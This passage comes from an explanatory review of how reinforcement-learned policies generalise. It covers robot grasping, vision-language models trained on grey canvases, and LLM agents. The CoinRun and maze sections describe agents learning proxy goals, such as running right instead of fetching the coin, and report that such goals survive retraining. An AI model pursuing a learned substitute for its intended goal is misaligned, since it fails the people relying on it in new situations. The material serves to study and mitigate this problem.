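Visual changes reduced the two versions' success rates by about the same proportion. The versions differed much more when something went wrong with the movement. If the object suddenly changed position, the imitating robot kept moving towards the old position. The other robot had missed many grasps during its own training and had learned to try again.

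*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) repeated the comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning with a stronger imitator, trained on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early. Average success under changed conditions was 62% for imitation and 77% for reinforcement learning, compared with roughly 55% and 75% in the original study. The stronger imitator narrowed the gap, but reinforcement learning still did better on average. The two were nearly equal on visual changes (74% and 76%) and furthest apart on changes to the movement (46% and 82%).

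The two methods also work well together. Poyarkov and colleagues added a temporary penalty for straying from the imitating policy and reached the same 77% with half as many reinforcement learning steps. Starting from the imitating policy without the penalty reached only 69%, and the robot coped poorly with changed movements. Chu and colleagues saw a similar failure after too much imitation.

All of this evidence comes from one simulated task, picking something up and putting it down.

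### The coin at the end of the level

A policy can also carry over to a new task and do the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent trained on the game CoinRun learned to run right rather than to get the coin. The training levels had a wide variety of obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the far right, so both behaviors earned the same reward. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ran past it.

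Success rates can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The trained agent mostly collected coins that happened to be in its way rather than seeking them out.

To test what the agent was running towards, the original experimenters also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, but its critic gave the highest value to standing next to the wall. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same correct reward.

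Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent generalise much better. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

In other games, agents need more varied levels to learn the real goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three small maze games where a substitute goal usually works. For example, an agent can usually find the cheese by going to the top left corner, because the cheese is nearly always there. Agents learned the real goal only when the substitute didn't work in about 1% of levels in one game and about 10% in the other two.

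Rare exceptions are easy to ignore because they hardly affect the average. Suppose a solved level earns 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 10 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the corner still averages at least 0.99, so it has at most 0.01 to gain from learning about cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing levels by *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result on a level:

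$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here *V*(π, θ) is the average return of policy π on level θ. For an agent that always runs to the corner, regret is zero on levels where the cheese is in the corner and high on the exceptions, where it is somewhere else. A program that replays high-regret levels soon fills the training with these exceptions. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1% of levels were exceptions.

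The method needs to know the best possible result, which is often hard to estimate. In a game about keys and chests, one version used the best score the agent had achieved so far. The agent seldom did well on the levels that mattered, so this estimate was too low, and the method did worse than choosing levels at random. The reward also has to be correct in exceptional levels, where designers are most likely to have missed something.

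It is difficult to predict which substitute an agent will learn. In one of the original experiments, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their mazes, where agents usually followed shape more than colour. When they trained agents on one object and then on another, preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. Retraining on a better reward may therefore not remove a goal that an agent has already learned.

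### Learning from grey canvases

Something similar can happen when a vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on geometry questions and replaced every picture with a plain grey canvas. They then tested it on new questions with the real pictures. The untrained model got 17.5% right, and these are the gains after training:

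| What came with each question in training | Gain in points | Share of the gain with real images |
|---|---|---|
| The real image | 23.8 | 100% |
| A text description based on the image | 17.1 | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 57% |
| A grey canvas | 12.5 | 52% |

Training on grey canvases recovered 78% of the gain for the model with 7 billion parameters. Better formatting explains only part of this, because the smaller model gained about as large a share on questions it had given a readable answer to before training.

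The trained models did use the pictures in the test. When Ye and colleagues removed them, nearly all the improvement disappeared, even for the model that had trained on real images. A model that can already read diagrams reasonably well can apparently learn to reason better about geometry without any diagrams, then combine the two skills. A higher score on an image benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to see better.

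Ye and colleagues tested this more directly with pairs of plots that differed in one detail. The question was the same for both plots, and the model had to answer correctly each time. When an arrow marked the point, training on real images raised the score for reading its value by 14.3 points, and training on grey canvases raised it by 13.8. When the question only named the point and the model had to find it, training on real images raised the score by 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

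Longer training made this worse. In two 400-step runs on real images, where training could also change the image-processing part of the model, the geometry score rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, but the score for locating a named point fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. Tracking only the geometry score would have hidden this decline. The 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better, and its score for locating points rose by 3.5 percentage points after ordinary training on real images.

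### Questions that a model can't answer without looking

Ye and colleagues then built new training questions. The model had to need the picture to answer them correctly (*visual necessity*), and it had to succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so that a group of attempts contained something to learn from (*learnability*).

One of their plots shows eight labelled points with the question "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. A second version of the plot moves only K8, to (6, −1), so the answer becomes 6. A model that ignores the picture can't tell the two versions apart. The question also doesn't name K8, so the model has to find the point before it can read the coordinate.

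To measure both conditions, Ye and colleagues had the untrained model answer each question 16 times with the picture and 16 times without. If *b* is the success rate with the picture and *q* the rate without it, the question has visual necessity when *b* − *q* is above zero and learnability when *b* is strictly between 0 and 1:

| Invented example | With the picture | Without it | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
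| The K8 question | 7 of 16 | 0 of 16 | Yes |
| The text already gives the answer | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | No, the picture adds nothing |
| The plot is too crowded to read | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | No, every attempt fails |

With a success rate of 7 in 16, about 93% of groups of five attempts would contain both a success and a failure. Nearly 93% of the real training questions met both conditions. Without the pictures, the model answered only 0.3% correctly.

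Ye and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary reward, half for a correct answer and half for the right format. The training plots had 8 or 12 points, and the test plots were harder, with 20. The model's success rate at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. It also improved at two tasks it had not been trained on, reading marked points (from 61% to 89%) and named points (from 62% to 95%).

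A grey-canvas control had almost no effect this time. After 30 steps, models trained with pictures scored an average of about 35 points higher than models trained without them, across four pairs of runs. In another control, Ye and colleagues kept the pictures but added a caption that let the model work out the answer. These models earned nearly full marks for correctness during training but improved by only 12 points on the test, compared with 32 for models that had to use the pictures. Even in the successful runs, training reward was a poor guide to progress, because it passed 97% of its maximum by step 13 while the model kept getting better at finding points in new plots until about step 75.

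### What separates the cases?

Most of these results make sense if a policy can be relied on to learn only what it needs to earn the reward. It may learn more, but reinforcement learning with a correct rule doesn't guarantee that.

ViGaL's training prompts described the Snake board in words as well as showing a picture, so the model didn't have to look at the picture. When Xie and colleagues removed the pictures from training, the average on the three groups of tests still rose from 49.1% to 59.6%, about 80% of the gain with pictures, which raised it to 62.3%. The game results are good evidence that reasoning can carry over to new subjects, but much weaker evidence that vision can.

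The robot that put objects on a plate had to look for the object because its position changed between attempts, and it learned to follow the object when it moved. But each training scene contained only one object, so the robot could earn the full reward while ignoring which object it was told to pick up. With two familiar objects on the table, its success rate fell from 93.8% to 75.0%, and with two new ones it fell to 57.8%. It still grasped the right one of two familiar objects 82% of the time, presumably because the underlying model had already learned the words.

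*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) trained the robot model π₀.₅ further with reinforcement learning on LIBERO's tabletop tasks, always using the same instructions and scenes. On tests that swapped objects around or changed the task, the standard model scored within 4 points of its score before this training. Familiar movements already earned the reward, so the model didn't have to connect the instructions with what was on the table.

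Language-model agents trained in one environment get mixed results in quite different ones. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. Most improved in the new environments, but some got worse, and all fell well short of what training in the test environment itself achieved. In preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), performance in unseen environments dropped as scores in the training environment rose.

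Even a well-designed task may teach only a narrow skill. Ye and colleagues' model improved from 76.8% to 94.8% at locating points in coordinate plots drawn by another program, but its scores on tables and other styles of plot changed by at most 5.3 points. Training only on the new questions also lowered accuracy on a broad set of ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. With a mixture of one-third new questions, ordinary accuracy was 51.9% and the model kept more than 80% of the improvement in locating points. Training on ordinary questions alone produced none of that improvement.
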